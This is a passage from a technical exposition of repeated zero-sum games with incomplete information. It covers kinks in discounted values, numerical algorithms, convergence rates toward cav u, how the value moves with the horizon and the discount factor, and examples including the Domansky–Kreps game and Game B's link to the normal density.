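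For δ below 1/3, the graph of v_δ has a kink at the even prior, p = 1/2. The slope of v_δ at p = 0 is 1, because n·v_δ(1/n) tends to 1, and by symmetry the slope at p = 1 is −1. When p is slightly below 1/2, the next belief q = p/(1−p) is slightly below 1, so v_δ(q) is close to 1−q. Since (1−p)(1−q) = 1−2p, v_δ(p) is close to (1−δ)p + δ(1−2p), which has slope 1−3δ. By symmetry, the slope just above 1/2 is −(1−3δ), which differs from 1−3δ when δ is below 1/3.

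A kink in v_δ at one belief produces kinks at others. For p below 1/2, v_δ(p) is a smooth term plus δ(1−p)v_δ(q), where δ(1−p) is smooth and positive and q increases smoothly with p. So if v_δ has a kink at q, it also has one at p. For p above 1/2, the same holds with p replaced by 1−p.

It remains to show that every rational belief leads to 1/2. Let a:b be the odds of state a against state b, in whole numbers with no common factor. If a is smaller than b, the next belief has odds a:(b−a). If a is larger, we apply the formula to 1−p, and the odds become (a−b):b. This is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction, and it ends at 1:1 because a and b have no common factor. For example, starting from p = 2/5, the odds are 2:3, 2:1, 1:1. There is therefore a kink at every rational p strictly between 0 and 1. If p is irrational, the subtraction never ends.

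The same steps give the drop in slope at each kink. Each subtraction multiplies the drop by δ and by the ratio of the sum of the odds before the subtraction to the sum after it. If p has denominator n and its odds reach 1:1 after k subtractions, the drop at p is nδ^k(1−3δ). For δ = 0.2, it is 0.8 at 1/2, 0.24 at 1/3 and 0.08 at 2/5.

The kinks also account for all the bending of the graph. The odds that lead to a:b in one subtraction are a:(a+b) and (a+b):b, and their denominators add up to 3(a+b). The kinks that lie k+1 subtractions from 1:1 therefore add up to 3δ times those that lie k subtractions away, and the grand total is

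2(1−3δ)(1 + 3δ + 9δ² + …) = 2.

This equals the total fall in slope, from 1 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 1, so the graph of v_δ has no smoothly curved stretch. It has no straight stretch either, because every interval contains rational numbers. At δ = 1/3 the formula gives every kink a size of zero.

The kinks also complicate optimal play. *Player Type Distributions as State Variables and Information Revelation* shows that if the discounted value is differentiable, the belief can replace the whole history of moves. In Game A with δ between 0 and 1/3, the value is not differentiable at any rational belief. At a kink, many straight lines touch the graph from above, and each corresponds to a different pair of payoffs that the uninformed player can concede in the two states. The right pair may depend on how play reached that belief.

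### Value iteration for larger discount factors

When δ is above 1/3, the largest x is not always the best one, and the short formula fails. The usual numerical method is value iteration, which starts with any guess f_0 for v_δ, inserts it into the right-hand side of the discounted recursion to get f_1, inserts f_1 to get f_2, and so on. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so after m rounds it is at most δ^m times the largest error of f_0.

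If the starting guess is zero, f_m is the value of the discounted game with all payoffs after stage m removed. If payoffs also lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most δ^m. Bringing this bound below 0.01 takes 44 rounds at δ = 0.9, 459 at δ = 0.99 and 4,603 at δ = 0.999. Bringing it below 0.001 at δ = 0.99 takes 688.

These counts are worst cases, and a better starting guess reduces the work. Iterates that start from cav u never decrease, so each is a lower bound for v_δ, while iterates that start from the one-stage value v_1 never increase, so each is an upper bound. The gap between the two limits the remaining error. In Game A with δ = 1/2 and an even prior, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.5 at the start, and 0.281 and 0.375 after one iteration.

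Any function that the recursion does not raise is an upper bound, and for Game A there is a very good one. If we insert c·p(1−p) for v_δ, the right-hand side becomes a quadratic in x with a peak of

p(1−p)·(1−δ+2δc)² / (4δc).

This equals c·p(1−p) when c = (1+√δ)/(2√δ). The condition x ≤ min(p, 1−p) can only lower the maximum, so v_δ(p) is at most c·p(1−p). For an even prior, this bound is 0.302 at δ = 1/2 and 0.2507 at δ = 0.99. The value cannot be below 0.25, so at δ = 0.99 it is known to within 0.001 before any iteration.

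A computer must also store each f_m, a function on all beliefs, for example by computing it on an evenly spaced grid and interpolating linearly. For Game A the slopes lie between −1 and 1, so the interpolation on a grid of spacing s differs from a concave function by at most s/2. This error recurs in every round and can add up to δs/(2(1−δ)), or 49.5s at δ = 0.99. Keeping the total below 0.01 in the worst case requires about 5,000 grid points.

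The same grid works for a fixed horizon T. The accumulated error is at most (T−1)s/4, and computation grows in proportion to T, whereas the linear program doubles in size with each added stage.

### An algorithm for the limit

Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, give an algorithm for the undiscounted infinite game, whose value is cav u. They rescale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, choose a tolerance ε and round 1/ε up to a whole number C. The algorithm first computes u at every belief whose coordinates are multiples of 1/C, solving one small linear program for each belief. It then solves a larger linear program to find the weights on these beliefs that maximize the weighted average of u, subject to the weighted average of the beliefs being equal to the prior. The weights also give the informed player a strategy, through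 the splitting lemma.

With K states, the first step solves at most (C+1)^K programs. For a fixed number of states, the running time is therefore polynomial in 1/ε and in the numbers of actions. With C = 100, the grid has 101 beliefs for two states, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five.

In Game C, the algorithm's result depends on the grid. With C = 4, the grid contains the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4, and the algorithm returns the exact value 1 at the even prior. With C = 10, the nearest grid beliefs are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, where u is 0.8, so the algorithm returns 0.8. Payoffs in Game C range from −2 to 4, so the error at C = 10 is guaranteed to be at most 0.6 on the original scale, and the actual error is 0.2.

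The published proof of the error bound has a gap. It replaces each belief in the optimal split with the nearest grid belief, but the new beliefs may no longer average to the prior. With two states, this is easily fixed by dividing each belief's weight between the two neighboring grid beliefs, which preserves the average and adds an error of at most 1/C. With four or more states, the bound also needs a finer grid than C = 1/ε, because small changes in several coordinates can add up to a larger change in u.

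Gilpin and Sandholm also explain why they use an approximation. In an example from Aumann and Maschler, the informed player's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational solution, so no such program built directly from the payoffs can produce that strategy.

For a finite horizon or a fixed δ, the algorithm's result is only a lower bound on the value. In Game B it returns 0 at every prior, so it does not include any of what the informed player can gain in a short game.

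## Bounding the gap, and the direction in which the value moves

Both v_T and v_δ are at least cav u, so to prove the Aumann–Maschler theorem we only need an upper bound on the gap that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer or the players more patient. The proof compares how much the informed player gains by using the secret with how far this moves the uninformed player's belief. The belief stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep making large moves, and the extra gains must shrink. Renault's article gives the proof for plain averages of the stage payoffs, and the same steps work for any stage weights.

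### What one stage can earn above u

For any fixed strategy of the informed player, we may assume by the minimax theorem that the uninformed player knows the strategy and can therefore compute the belief p before every stage. The uninformed player then plays an optimal mixed action for the averaged matrix at p.

As before, x(i|k) is the probability of row i in state k, and P(i) is its overall probability. If the informed player drew the row from P in every state, the expected payoff would be at most u(p). The actual payoff can be higher only because x(i|k) differs from P(i). If no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, the excess is at most

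M · Σ_k p(k) Σ_i |x(i|k) − P(i)|.

By Bayes' rule, row i changes the belief in state k by p(k)·(x(i|k) − P(i)) / P(i). When we average the size of this change over the rows, P(i) cancels, and summing over the states gives the same double sum. Hence

expected stage payoff ≤ u(p) + M · E‖p′ − p‖,

where p′ is the belief after the stage and ‖p′ − p‖ is the sum of the absolute changes over all states. With two states it is twice the change in the probability of state a.

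Adding a constant to every payoff shifts v_T, v_δ and cav u by that constant, so the gap does not change. We can therefore center the payoffs on zero and take M to be half the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. M is then 1/2 in Game A and 3 in Game B.

For a particular game, the constant may be much smaller. Suppose the informed player picks Top with probability s in state a and r in state b. The expected change in the probability of state a is then 2p(1−p)·|s−r|. In Game A, the uninformed player's optimal action at p is to play Left with probability 1−p. The stage payoff is then p(1−p)(1+s−r), which exceeds u(p) by p(1−p)(s−r), at most half the expected change. In Game B, the optimal action is to play Left with probability (2−p)/4, and the stage payoff is 2p(1−p)(s−r). Since u is zero in Game B, the gain is at most the expected change, while the general bound is six times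 the expected change.

### How far the belief can move

Take one state and let p_t be the belief in it after stage t, with p_0 = p. Because beliefs form a martingale, the expected value of p_t·p_(t−1) equals that of p_(t−1)². Expanding the square gives

E[(p_t − p_(t−1))²] = E[p_t²] − E[p_(t−1)²].

When we add these up over T stages, all terms cancel except E[p_T²] − p². Since p_T lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most p_T, whose expected value is p. The expected squared changes therefore add up to at most p(1−p), however many stages there are.

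At an even prior, the expected sum of squared changes in belief is at most 1/4. Full disclosure reaches this bound in one stage, because the belief moves by 1/2. The lottery that moves the belief to 3/4 or 1/4 contributes 1/16 and leaves at most 3/16 for later stages.

The sizes of the changes in belief, unlike their squares, can add up to any amount. If the belief moves by about 1/(2√n) in each of n stages, the squares add up to about 1/4 and the sizes to about √n/2. But √n/2 grows more slowly than n, so the average change per stage falls towards zero.

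### The bound for any stage weights

Let stage t have weight w_t. The beliefs before stage t average to the prior p, and u never exceeds the concave function cav u, so the expected value of u at those beliefs is at most cav u(p). The informed player's total payoff therefore exceeds cav u(p) by at most M times the weighted sum of expected changes in belief.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. The square of an expected change is at most the expected square, so for each state k

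Σ_t w_t · E|p_t(k) − p_(t−1)(k)| ≤ √(Σ_t w_t²) · √(p(k)(1−p(k))).

Adding over the states gives

gap ≤ M · C(p) · √(Σ_t w_t²), with C(p) = Σ_k √(p(k)(1−p(k))).

The weights matter only through the sum of their squares. In the T-stage game this is T · (1/T²) = 1/T. In the discounted game it is (1−δ)²(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (1−δ)²/(1−δ²) = (1−δ)/(1+δ). So

v_T(p) − cav u(p) ≤ M·C(p)/√T,

v_δ(p) − cav u(p) ≤ M·C(p)·√((1−δ)/(1+δ)).

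Both bounds go to zero, so v_T and v_δ converge to cav u.

With two states and an even prior, C(p) = 1. The gap is then at most 0.1M for T = 100 and √(0.01/1.99) ≈ 0.071M for δ = 0.99. With the smaller constants found above, these bounds become 0.025 and 0.018 in Game A, and 0.05 and 0.035 in Game B.

Mertens and Zamir found the largest total that the expected changes can reach. According to Sandomirskiy (2012), in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States*, it is close to 0.4√T for an even prior and a long horizon, slightly below the 0.5√T that the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above allows. The 1/√T rate cannot be improved in general, because Zamir showed in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information* that some games have a gap of at least a constant times 1/√T.

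### Why the gap in Game A is much smaller

The step that replaces u by cav u leaves out a loss. In Game A, u(q) = q(1−q), so each change in the belief lowers the expected value of u for the rest of the game. By the same cancellation of squares, the expected value of u before stage t is exactly p(1−p) minus the sum of the expected squared changes in the belief up to then.

Suppose the expected squared change at stage t is s². The move gains at most w_t·s/2 at that stage and loses s² in each later stage. If the later stages have total weight W_t, the net gain is at most w_t·s/2 − W_t·s². This bound is largest at s = w_t/(4W_t), where it equals w_t²/(16W_t).

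In the discounted game, w_t = (1−δ)δ^(t−1) and W_t = δ^t. Summing over all stages gives

v_δ(p) − p(1−p) ≤ (1−δ)/(16δ).

At δ = 0.99 this is about 0.0006, compared with 0.018 from Cauchy–Schwarz.

In the T-stage game, W_t = (T−t)/T, and the last stage needs separate treatment because no stage follows it. It adds at most 1/(4T), so

v_T(p) − p(1−p) ≤ (1/T)·[1/4 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1))/16].

At T = 100 this upper bound is 0.0057. Using the secret only in the last stage yields a gap of 0.0025 at an even prior, so the true gap there lies between 0.0025 and 0.0057. The table compares the bounds with the exact gap at p = 1/2 in the shortest games.

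| Number of stages T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gap | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Bound that includes the later cost | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.115 | 0.091 |
| Bound from Cauchy–Schwarz, 1/(4√T) | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

In Game B, u is zero at every belief, so moving the belief costs nothing later and this improvement is not available.

The order of moves within a stage also affects the rate. Sorin proved in *A Note on the Value of Zero-Sum Sequential Repeated Games* that the gap is at most a constant divided by T when the players move one after the other instead of simultaneously.

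### Games with many states

The constant C(p) reaches its maximum, √(d−1), when all d states are equally likely. With 1,024 equally likely states and 100 stages, the bound on the gap is 3.2M, which is useless because no gap can exceed 2M.

*The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (Neyman, 2018) replaces √(d−1) with √(2 log d), where log is the natural logarithm. This lowers the bound in the same example to 0.37M. Neyman's bound is tighter than the older one when there are four or more equally likely states, and slightly looser when there are two or three.

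The older proof treats each state separately, as though the belief in every state could move as much as possible at the same time. Neyman uses a single measure of uncertainty for all the states together, the entropy H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log p(k). Entropy is zero when the state is certain and at most log d. Let h_t be the expected fall in entropy at stage t. A result from information theory, Pinsker's inequality, implies that the expected change in belief at that stage, summed over the states, is at most √(2h_t). Since entropy cannot fall below zero, the h_t add up to at most H(p). Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

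gap ≤ M · √(2H(p)) · √(Σ_t w_t²).

Neyman states this for plain averages, where the last factor is 1/√T, but the argument doesn't require equal weights. With δ = 0.99 and 1,024 equally likely states, the bound is 0.26M.

A rare state adds little entropy, so the bound also works for an infinite list of states if the prior concentrates enough on a few of them.

Neyman also proves that √(log d) is the right order of growth as long as d is at most 2^T. The proof combines ℓ independent copies of Game B, each with its own secret state, so d = 2^ℓ. At every stage, the informed player chooses which copy determines the payoff. By spending T/ℓ stages on each copy in turn, the player gets the gap of Game B with T/ℓ stages, which is at least c√(ℓ/T) for some constant c > 0. The largest payoff is still 3, and cav u is still zero, so the gap equals the value.

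In this construction the players need more actions as the number of states grows. For a fixed number of rows and columns, Neyman announces a bound that does not depend on the number of states and shrinks like √(log T / T). Sandomirskiy quotes a version of that result without the logarithm.

Without such a limit on the actions, having infinitely many states can slow convergence. Sandomirskiy shows that the 1/√T rate holds in every game exactly when Σ_k p(k)·√(log(1/p(k))) is finite, apart from borderline cases that differ from 1/√T by less than any power of T. If the prior probability of state k is proportional to 1/(k·(log k)^(5/4)), the sum is infinite, and in some games the gap shrinks only at about the rate T^(−1/4). If the state is a number drawn from a continuous distribution, the gap may not vanish, though Sandomirskiy's example needs payoffs that are discontinuous at every state.

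### A longer horizon never raises the value

At an even prior, the value of Game A falls with each added stage, from one stage to four. The value never rises with T in any game of this kind, and Renault suggests a proof by induction from the recursion and the concavity of v_T.

Suppose that v_T ≤ v_(T−1) at every belief. For any first-stage lottery x, the recursion for T+1 stages adds up

g(p, x) + T·Σ_i P(i)·v_T(p_i)

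and divides by T+1. Split the T copies of v_T into T−1 copies and one more. In the T−1 copies, replace v_T by v_(T−1), which is at least as large. Together with g(p, x) they are now the expression that the T-stage recursion maximizes, so their sum is at most T·v_T(p). The remaining copy, Σ_i P(i)·v_T(p_i), is at most v_T(p) because v_T is concave. The total is at most (T+1)·v_T(p), so v_(T+1)(p) ≤ v_T(p). For T = 1 there are no copies to replace, so the argument also starts the induction.

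By concavity, revealing information cannot help the informed player in the remaining stages. So although an extra stage gives them another chance to use the secret, it adds no more to their total payoff than the average stage of the shorter game.

### Greater patience never raises the value

Sorin's proof for the discounted game, which Shaiderman writes out, starts from an identity. Take a discount factor δ and a larger one, δ′. Let A_s be the δ-discounted total of the payoffs from stage s on, that is, (1−δ)(g_s + δg_(s+1) + δ²g_(s+2) + …). Then the δ′-discounted payoff equals

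c·A_1 + c·(δ′−δ)·(A_2 + δ′A_3 + δ′²A_4 + …), with c = (1−δ′)/(1−δ).

The weights are positive and add up to one, so a patient player's total is a weighted average of a less patient player's totals from different starting stages. For δ = 0.9 and δ′ = 0.99, the total from the first stage has weight 0.1, the total from the second has weight 0.009, and each later weight is 0.99 times the one before.

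If the uninformed player can hold every A_s to v_δ(p) in expectation, the mixture is also at most v_δ(p), so v_δ′(p) ≤ v_δ(p). Shaiderman's version includes a lemma that any optimal strategy for the δ-game does this, but the lemma is false as stated, even for a game with a single state. Let Top pay 0 against Left and 1 against Right, and let Bottom pay −10 against both. The value is 0, because the uninformed player can always choose Left. Now let the uninformed player choose Left at every stage unless the first row was Bottom, in which case they switch to Right forever. This strategy is still optimal at δ = 0.9, because opening with Bottom and then always playing Top earns 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. But the payoffs from the second stage on are all 1, which is above the value, and at δ′ = 0.99 the same play earns 0.89.

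The uninformed player can avoid the problem by restarting at random, an idea Shaiderman uses to prove the main theorem of the same paper. Before each stage after the first, with probability 1 − δ/δ′, the player forgets everything and restarts an optimal strategy for the δ-game.

We can treat the δ′-game as one that continues with probability δ′ after each stage. A run of the strategy reaches the next stage if the game continues and the uninformed player does not restart, which has probability δ′ × δ/δ′ = δ. Each run is therefore a δ-game. The restart coin is independent of the state, so each run begins with prior p. The informed player remembers earlier runs but gains nothing from this, because the opponent has discarded them. The expected sum of payoffs in a run is thus at most v_δ(p)/(1−δ).

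The game lasts 1/(1−δ′) stages on average and each run lasts 1/(1−δ), so the expected number of runs is (1−δ)/(1−δ′). The expected sum of payoffs is at most v_δ(p)/(1−δ′), so dividing it by the expected length of the game gives at most v_δ(p). When δ = 0.9 and δ′ = 0.99, the uninformed player restarts with probability 1/11 before each stage and plays ten runs of ten stages on average. The weight on each stage in Sorin's identity is the expected number of runs that begin at that stage, divided by the expected total number of runs.

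The proof uses only that the state has the prior distribution at the start of each run, so Shaiderman can extend the result to some games with a changing state.

### Restarting after a fixed number of stages

In a T-stage game, the uninformed player can also restart, but only at set times. In a game of mT stages, the player can use an optimal T-stage strategy in the first T stages, forget everything, use it again in the next T, and so on. Each block pays at most v_T(p) on average, so v_(mT)(p) ≤ v_T(p). More generally, the player can use an optimal S-stage strategy and then an optimal T-stage one, so

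(S+T)·v_(S+T)(p) ≤ S·v_S(p) + T·v_T(p).

This does not show that v_3 ≤ v_2. To repeat Sorin's argument, we would have to write the average over three stages as a mixture of the averages over stages 1–2 and stages 2–3. Stage 1 belongs only to the first pair, so that pair needs weight 2/3 to give stage 1 its weight of 1/3. The second pair also needs weight 2/3, because stage 3 belongs only to it. The weights then add up to 4/3 instead of 1, and stage 2 gets weight 2/3 instead of 1/3. Discounting avoids this because what remains of a discounted game after any stage has the same form as the whole game.

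If T is large enough, v_T(p) is as close to cav u(p) as we like, so the uninformed player can repeat an optimal T-stage strategy to keep the average payoff at most slightly above cav u(p) in all sufficiently long games. Together with the informed player's splitting strategy, this proves that cav u is the uniform value. In Game A at an even prior, for example, v_100 is at most 0.2558. If the uninformed player repeats an optimal 100-stage strategy, at most 99 stages fall in an unfinished block, and no payoff exceeds 1. The average payoff is therefore below 0.266 in every game of 10,000 stages or more.

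### Games with other signals

The induction for v_T relied on both players seeing the rows and columns chosen, so the uninformed player learns the same thing from a stage whichever column they choose. If the players receive other signals instead, a column may give the uninformed player a good stage payoff but no information, and the simple recursion no longer applies.

In *A note on the monotonicity of Vn* (1987), Lehrer gave an example with such signals where the three-stage value is higher than the two-stage value. In *A Note on Repeated Games with Non-Monotonic Value* (1997), Yariv found that this can happen even when the rule that generates the signals is the same in every state. In that example, the value falls from one stage to two and rises at three.

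The uninformed player can restart under any signals by ignoring the old ones, and this limits how far the value can rise. Restarting gives 3v_3 ≤ 2v_2 + v_1, so v_3 − v_2 is at most a third of v_1 − v_2, and v_3 can exceed v_2 only if v_2 < v_1. Also, v_4 cannot exceed v_2 in either example. Random restarts work in these games too, so v_δ never rises with δ, even where v_T rises with T.

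## Converting a discount factor into a number of stages

The number of stages that corresponds to a given discount factor depends on the game. In some games, the discounted game with δ = 0.99 has the same value as the 100-stage game. In Game B it has the same value as a game of about 200 stages, and in Game A about 1,000. T = 100 seems the natural comparison because a game that stops with probability 0.01 after each stage lasts 100 stages on average.

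The horizon that matches δ is the T at which v_T(p) is closest to v_δ(p). This T depends on how fast each value's gap from their common limit shrinks. Zamir's 1971 paper showed that the gap is of order 1/√T in some games, and described others where it is of order (log T)/T or 1/T. For the discounted game, Hörner and Takahashi (2016), in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, credit Aumann and Maschler with the rate √(1−δ), and add that convergence is much faster in the special classes Zamir studied.

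Finding the matching T requires the rate and the constant in front of it. In the games below, the T-stage and discounted recursions give both constants.

### A total gain that stops growing

In 1994, Victor Domansky and Victoria Kreps found a game in which the informed player's total advantage does not grow with the number of stages. The simplest version of the game follows.

| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
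|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The averaged matrix has 2p−1 in the top left corner, 1−2p in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Its value is 0 at every p, so the gap equals the value of the repeated game. The informed player can play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which earns p against Left and 1−p against Right, and so guarantees the smaller of the two. This reveals the state, and the player earns nothing afterwards.

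The informed player cannot earn more in total, however long the game. Take p ≤ 1/2 and suppose that the total from the later stages is at most the smaller of the updated probabilities of the two states. Suppose also that the uninformed player chooses Left now, while the informed player chooses Top with probability s in state a and r in state b. The present payoff is ps − (1−p)r. The later stages add at most (1−p)r after Top and p(1−s) after Bottom, where both bounds already include the probability of the row. The sum is at most p. By induction, T·v_T(p) = min(p, 1−p) for every T.

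With discounting, the same argument gives v_δ(p) = (1−δ)·min(p, 1−p). The finite game with the same value has 1/(1−δ) stages, which is the mean length of a game that continues with probability δ after each stage. At p = 1/2, the game with δ = 0.99 and the 100-stage game are both worth 0.005.

*On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) gives a simple condition under which T·v_T(p) stays bounded in games where u is zero everywhere. Suppose a finite set of Q mixed actions contains an optimal action for the uninformed player in the averaged matrix at every belief p. Then T·v_T(p) never exceeds Q·D, where D is the most that a change of state can alter any single payoff. In the Domansky–Kreps game, Left is optimal for p ≤ 1/2 and Right for larger p, so Q = 2. Since D is also 2, the bound is 4, well above the true total, which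 is at most 1/2.

The proof divides the beliefs into zones, one for each of the Q actions. If the new belief is sure to stay within a zone, the uninformed player can use that zone's action and lose nothing at this stage. To gain anything, the informed player must sometimes move the belief out of the zone, which reveals a sizeable part of the secret.

When the test applies, the total T·v_T(p) rises with T to a finite limit, and the discounted total v_δ(p)/(1−δ) approaches the same limit as δ approaches 1. The discounted total cannot exceed this limit, because discounting only shrinks later gains. It gets arbitrarily close because the informed player can play an optimal N-stage strategy and then ignore its remaining private information, and the first N stages have almost equal weights when δ is near 1. So 1/(1−δ) is the right conversion for patient players in every game of this class, provided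 the limit is not zero.

Whether a game belongs to the class can depend on a detail of its rules. In a trading game that Bernard De Meyer and Hadiza Moussa Saley introduced in 2003, an asset is worth 0 or 1 and only one trader knows which. At every stage both traders name a price, and the one with the higher price buys a unit from the other at that price. If any price between 0 and 1 is allowed, the insider's total gain grows like √T. If prices must be multiples of a smallest currency unit 1/m, Sandomirskiy's test applies with Q = m and D = 1, and the total gain never exceeds m. When any price is allowed, the insider can profit from tiny price changes that each reveal little information, but a change of at least 1/m reveals a good deal.

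The limit is robust to many other changes in the rules, so this sensitivity is easy to miss. *Price dynamics on a stock market with asymmetric information* (De Meyer, 2010) shows that, as the game gets longer, the price path converges to the same random process for every trading mechanism that satisfies five conditions. One condition is that trades are the same whether traders count in dollars or in cents, and a smallest currency unit violates it.

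### Game B and the normal density

In Game B, the uninformed player's optimal action in the averaged matrix is unique and changes continuously with p. Sandomirskiy proves that the total gain then grows like √T. We can also find the exact value for Game B.

If the informed player makes Top and Bottom equally likely overall, so that the belief moves from p to p+x after Top and to p−x after Bottom, the stage payoff is x against either column. Making one row more likely doesn't help, because the player could then replace some plays of that row with the other at random, which improves the payoff against the worse column and weakens the signal.

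Write S_T(p) for the total T·v_T(p). The recursion is

S_(T+1)(p) = max over x ≤ min(p, 1−p) of [ x + (S_T(p+x) + S_T(p−x))/2 ].

Its solution involves coin flips. Let F_T(k) be the probability of at most k heads in T fair flips, and f_T(k) the probability of exactly k heads. Then, at the priors p = F_T(0), F_T(1), …, F_T(T−1),

S_T(p) = (T/2)·f_(T−1)(k), where p = F_T(k),

and the graph of S_T runs straight between these points and down to 0 at both ends.

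For one stage, the only such prior is 1/2, where the formula correctly gives 1/2. To go from T stages to T+1, let p = F_(T+1)(k). If the first flip is tails, the other T flips may contain up to k heads, and if it is heads, only up to k−1. So p is the average of F_T(k) and F_T(k−1), and the informed player can move the belief to each with probability 1/2. The step x is half their difference, or f_T(k)/2. The later stages add the average of (T/2)·f_(T−1)(k) and (T/2)·f_(T−1)(k−1), which is (T/2)·f_T(k). The sum is ((T+1)/2)·f_T(k), as the formula requires.

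No other step gives a larger total. The slope of S_T drops by exactly 2 at each of the listed priors, so as x grows, the total rises at rate 1 until p+x and p−x reach the two neighbouring priors, then falls at rate 1.

The normal distribution enters through the central limit theorem. The number of heads in T flips has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2, and for large T its distribution is close to normal. Let z be the point of the standard normal distribution with probability p to its left, and φ(p) the height of the density at z. Then f_(T−1)(k) is close to φ(p) divided by √T/2, so S_T(p) is close to √T·φ(p), and

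v_T(p) ≈ φ(p)/√T.

Mertens and Zamir (1976), in *The normal distribution and repeated games*, first proved this limit. The function φ is 0.399 at an even prior, 0.318 at p = 1/4 and 0.175 at p = 0.1. The table shows how accurate the approximation is at the even prior.

| Number of stages T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact v_T(1/2) in Game B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.0398 | 0.0282 |
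| φ(1/2)/√T | 0.399 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.199 | 0.178 | 0.0399 | 0.0282 |

Other games behave like Game B. Mertens and Zamir, in *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, treat all games with two states and two actions for each player, and find a gap of K(p)φ(p)/√T plus smaller terms, where φ is again a normal density at its p-quantile and K(p) depends on the payoffs. K can be zero, and must be in Game A because the gap there shrinks faster than 1/√T. De Meyer, in *Repeated Games and the Central Limit Theorem*, extends the argument to a larger class of games and traces the normal density to the central limit theorem.

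*Repeated games and partial differential equations* shows that √T times the gap converges in a class of games that includes Game B, if a certain differential equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. The limit need not be a normal density. Games in this class have square payoff matrices, and the informed player's optimal action in the averaged matrix is unique, uses every row and does not depend on p.

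### Game B with discounting

In the discounted version of Game B, the informed player again chooses a step x:

v_δ(p) = max over x of [ (1−δ)x + δ·(v_δ(p+x) + v_δ(p−x))/2 ].

When δ is close to 1, the best steps are small, and the average of v_δ(p+x) and v_δ(p−x) is about v_δ(p) + x²v″/2, where v″ is the second derivative of v_δ at p. It is negative, so moving the belief has a cost. The right-hand side is largest at x = (1−δ)/(δ|v″|), and inserting this gives

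v_δ(p)·|v″| = (1−δ)/(2δ).

The function φ satisfies an equation of the same form. When p increases by a small amount, z increases by 1/φ(p) times that amount, and the density changes at the rate −zφ(p) as z moves. So the slope of φ at p is −z and its second derivative is −1/φ(p), which means that φ·|φ″| = 1. Multiplying φ by a constant multiplies this product by the square of the constant. Hence

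v_δ(p) ≈ √((1−δ)/(2δ))·φ(p) ≈ √((1−δ)/2)·φ(p).

The first of these expressions is also an upper bound for every δ. The fourth derivative of φ is negative, so the terms the approximation omits can only lower the right-hand side, and the recursion does not raise this function. At an even prior and δ = 0.99, the bound is 0.0284.

Comparing φ(p)/√T with √((1−δ)/2)·φ(p) gives

T = 2/(1−δ),

which is twice the mean length. The prior drops out, so the conversion is the same at every p once the players are patient. At an even prior, the 100-stage game is worth 0.040 but the game with δ = 0.99, which also lasts 100 stages on average, is worth only 0.028. Hörner and Takahashi mention 1−δ = 2% as a frequent choice in macroeconomics. Its mean length is 50 stages, but in Game B it corresponds to a horizon of about 100.

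The factor of 2 comes from the squares of the stage weights. Let stage t have weight w_t, and let R_t be the sum of the squared weights from stage t on. If what remains of the game at stage t is worth √R_t·φ(p), the best small step at that stage yields a net gain of about w_t²·φ(p)/(2√R_t). This is also about how much √R_t·φ(p) falls from one stage to the next, so the guess is consistent. For any weights, as long as no stage counts for much, the value of Game B is therefore about

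φ(p)·√(Σ_t w_t²).

A slightly more precise conversion is T = (1+δ)/(1−δ), which comes from setting the two sums of squares in the general bound equal, 1/T = (1−δ)/(1+δ). For δ = 0.99 it gives 199 stages. By the same reasoning, this conversion should also apply to other games where a small movement of the belief brings a gain proportional to its size and a later loss proportional to its square, and where the curvature of u adds no further loss.

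At low δ, the conversion can depend on the prior. For δ up to 1/2, the largest possible step is always optimal in Game B, by the same slope argument as in Game A for δ up to 1/3. For p up to 1/2, the recursion becomes

v_δ(p) = (1−δ)p + (δ/2)·v_δ(2p).

At δ = 1/2, the solution is v_δ(p) = p(1−p). At an even prior, this equals 1/4, the same as v_2 and v_3. This agrees with the conversion (1+δ)/(1−δ), which gives 3 stages. At p = 1/4, v_δ is 0.188, which lies between v_2 = 0.25 and v_3 = 0.167, so no whole number of stages matches.

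In games like Game B, where convergence is slow, the players also compete over its speed when play is infinite and undiscounted. The informed player wants the average payoff to fall slowly towards cav u, and the uninformed player wants it to fall fast. Nowik and Zamir, in *The game for the speed of convergence in repeated games*, define a separate game about this speed and prove that it has a value when the gap is of order 1/√T.

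### Game A and the missing logarithm

In Game A, where u is curved, the informed player uses the secret much more sparingly. Suppose the player aims for a stage payoff of p(1−p) + y, where y is the extra gain from using the secret. The recursion for Game A then moves the belief up by y/(1−p) with probability 1−p and down by y/p with probability p. The expected squared change is

(1−p)·(y/(1−p))² + p·(y/p)² = y²/(p(1−p)).

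As in the earlier bound for Game A, every later stage earns that much less if the player then ignores the secret.

With n stages still to come after this one, the net gain is y − n·y²/(p(1−p)). It is largest at y = p(1−p)/(2n), where it equals p(1−p)/(4n). Adding this up over n = 1, 2, …, T−1 gives about p(1−p)(ln T)/4. The last stage and the small changes in the belief along the way add only an amount that stays bounded as T grows. Dividing by T, we get

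v_T(p) − p(1−p) ≈ p(1−p)·(ln T)/(4T).

In the discounted game, the net gain is (1−δ)y − δ·y²/(p(1−p)), whose maximum is (1−δ)²·p(1−p)/(4δ). The player can collect this again at every stage, and the sum 1 + δ + δ² + … is 1/(1−δ), so

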